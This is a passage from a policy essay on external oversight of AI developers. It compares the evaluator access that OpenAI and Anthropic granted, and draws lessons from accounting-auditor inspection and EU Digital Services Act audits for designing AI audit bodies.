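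OpenAI's firing of three safety employees in October adds to the doubts. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for the two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. The public evidence doesn't establish whether two of the three were fired over their contact with evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Even if OpenAI is right, some of their colleagues may now hesitate to tell an assessor about a problem. Written protection for staff who talk to assessors would reduce that hesitation without allowing them to publish trade secrets.

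### What Anthropic offered METR

Anthropic gave METR considerably more freedom in October, at least formally. The terms appear in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

| | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
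| **Team** | Six people for four months | Six people |
| **Scope** | Agreed claims, models and periods | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices |
| **Staff contact** | Approved employees, others through OpenAI | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues |
| **Off limits** | What OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture |
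| **Publication** | Own conclusions, with redactions that Apollo can explain | No veto by Anthropic, and narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly |

The difference in scope is probably the most important. METR can investigate a surprising result in other parts of the company, while Apollo may have to negotiate first. METR also no longer faces the veto that Anthropic held over its two reviews earlier in 2026.

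Anthropic gives evaluators one of three levels of access, and only METR has the highest. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, has the lowest and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. The February report overlooked the contractor platforms in this same field, so a reviewer with the least freedom to criticise Anthropic publicly is checking an area where Anthropic has already made a mistake. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the review.

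Reuters sources quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that as late as 5 October, OpenAI and Anthropic sought strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

A reviewer that depends on invitations may soften its report. METR and Redwood Research, which jointly investigated the Hugging Face attack, stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, its feedback had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they also said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and edited the report. This is the strongest evidence here against relying on voluntary access. A legal right of entry would remove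 most of the pressure to soften reports.

The other problem is that reviewers have limited capacity. The security consultant Jacob Krell says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects such a team to spend most of its time keeping up with documents. METR and Redwood had so much material from the Hugging Face attack that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Money may constrain METR less than other non-profits, since it had raised commitments of about $71m in the six months to August 2026, but it still has to find people who can do the work.

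### Who checks the auditors?

The longest experience with checking auditors comes from American company accounting. Companies hire their own auditors, and after the Enron accounting scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect those auditors. The board found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion in 46% of the audits it examined in 2023 and 39% in 2024. For the four largest firms, the figures were 26% and 20%.

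These figures mean that the auditors had not done enough to know whether the accounts were right, not that 39% of company accounts were wrong. The board also picks many audits because they look risky, so the rate among all audits is probably lower. Still, even with decades of experience and detailed standards, company auditors are not reliable without a further check, and AI auditors so far have neither that experience nor such standards.

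Some evidence suggests that the prospect of inspection improves audits. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies in countries that allowed PCAOB inspections with those in countries that refused them. Auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. The countries differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment, but it is consistent with the finding in Gujarat that auditors report more bad news when someone may check them.

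Auditors can also cheat their inspectors. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect, with help from former board employees, and its staff then went back over the files for those audits. In 2019, the firm agreed to pay $50m to settle charges over this and cheating on staff training exams. Keeping the choice of audits secret will be at least as hard in AI evaluation, a small field in which people often move between developers, evaluators and government. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for people who move between industry and auditing.

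They also propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. This non-profit would need government approval for its standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would create a real chance of discovering a missed fault, which Bova's payment scheme depends on. It could also plant known errors in a copy of a developer's evidence and count how many the auditor finds. That would measure the detection probability directly, although an auditor who finds planted scoring errors may still miss a flaw in the design of a test.

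The EU's Digital Services Act requires outside audits without a separate inspector of auditors. The largest online platforms and search engines must assess the risks that their services create, such as the spread of illegal content. They must also pay an outside auditor each year to examine their compliance with the Act, including those risk assessments, which is close to an audit of an AI developer's risk report. The Act bars fees that depend on the result and limits the other work that an auditor may do for the same platform, but the platform still chooses the auditor.

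A platform that receives an unfavourable opinion must respond within a month and give reasons for rejecting any recommendation. It must also publish the audit report. These duties make a critical audit harder to ignore than METR's reviews of Anthropic were. But the Act gives little detail on what a good risk assessment contains, so an auditor may find it easier to confirm that a platform followed a process than to show that it underestimated a risk.

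The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120m against X in December 2025, came from its own investigation. The Commission had reached its preliminary findings in July 2024, months before the first audit reports became public. This case suggests that a regulator that relies on private audits still needs its own investigators, but one case can't show that the audits are useless. No comparison shows whether the audits have made platforms' risk assessments more accurate.

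### Matching the body to the task

A government body is the best choice for tests that involve dangerous biological knowledge, secret cyber methods or the weights of an unreleased model. It should also decide on fines and release bans, whoever does the testing, because a private reviewer that could block a product would be a target for lawsuits and commercial pressure.

Licensed auditors are suited to work that many people can be trained to do to a common standard. They can rerun routine tests, compare logs with published results and check that a company follows its own security rules. A public body should assign them to companies at random, pay them from the levy and recheck a share of their work.

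Non-profit evaluators are more useful for designing new tests and challenging the reasoning in a risk report, where one good question can help more than many reruns of a test. Embedded assessors are best placed to check how a developer trains, monitors and uses its models before release. They should rotate every year or two, before they come to see the company's habits as normal. Insurers could assess the risk of smaller and more frequent losses, such as data leaks or damage by AI agents to customers' systems, because they would soon learn from claims whether their estimates were right.

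A government that can afford only about 50 specialists can't do all the testing itself. It would probably get more from them if most of them assigned reviews to other people and rechecked the work. It would still need a few who regularly test models themselves, because people who have stopped testing may no longer recognise a bad test.
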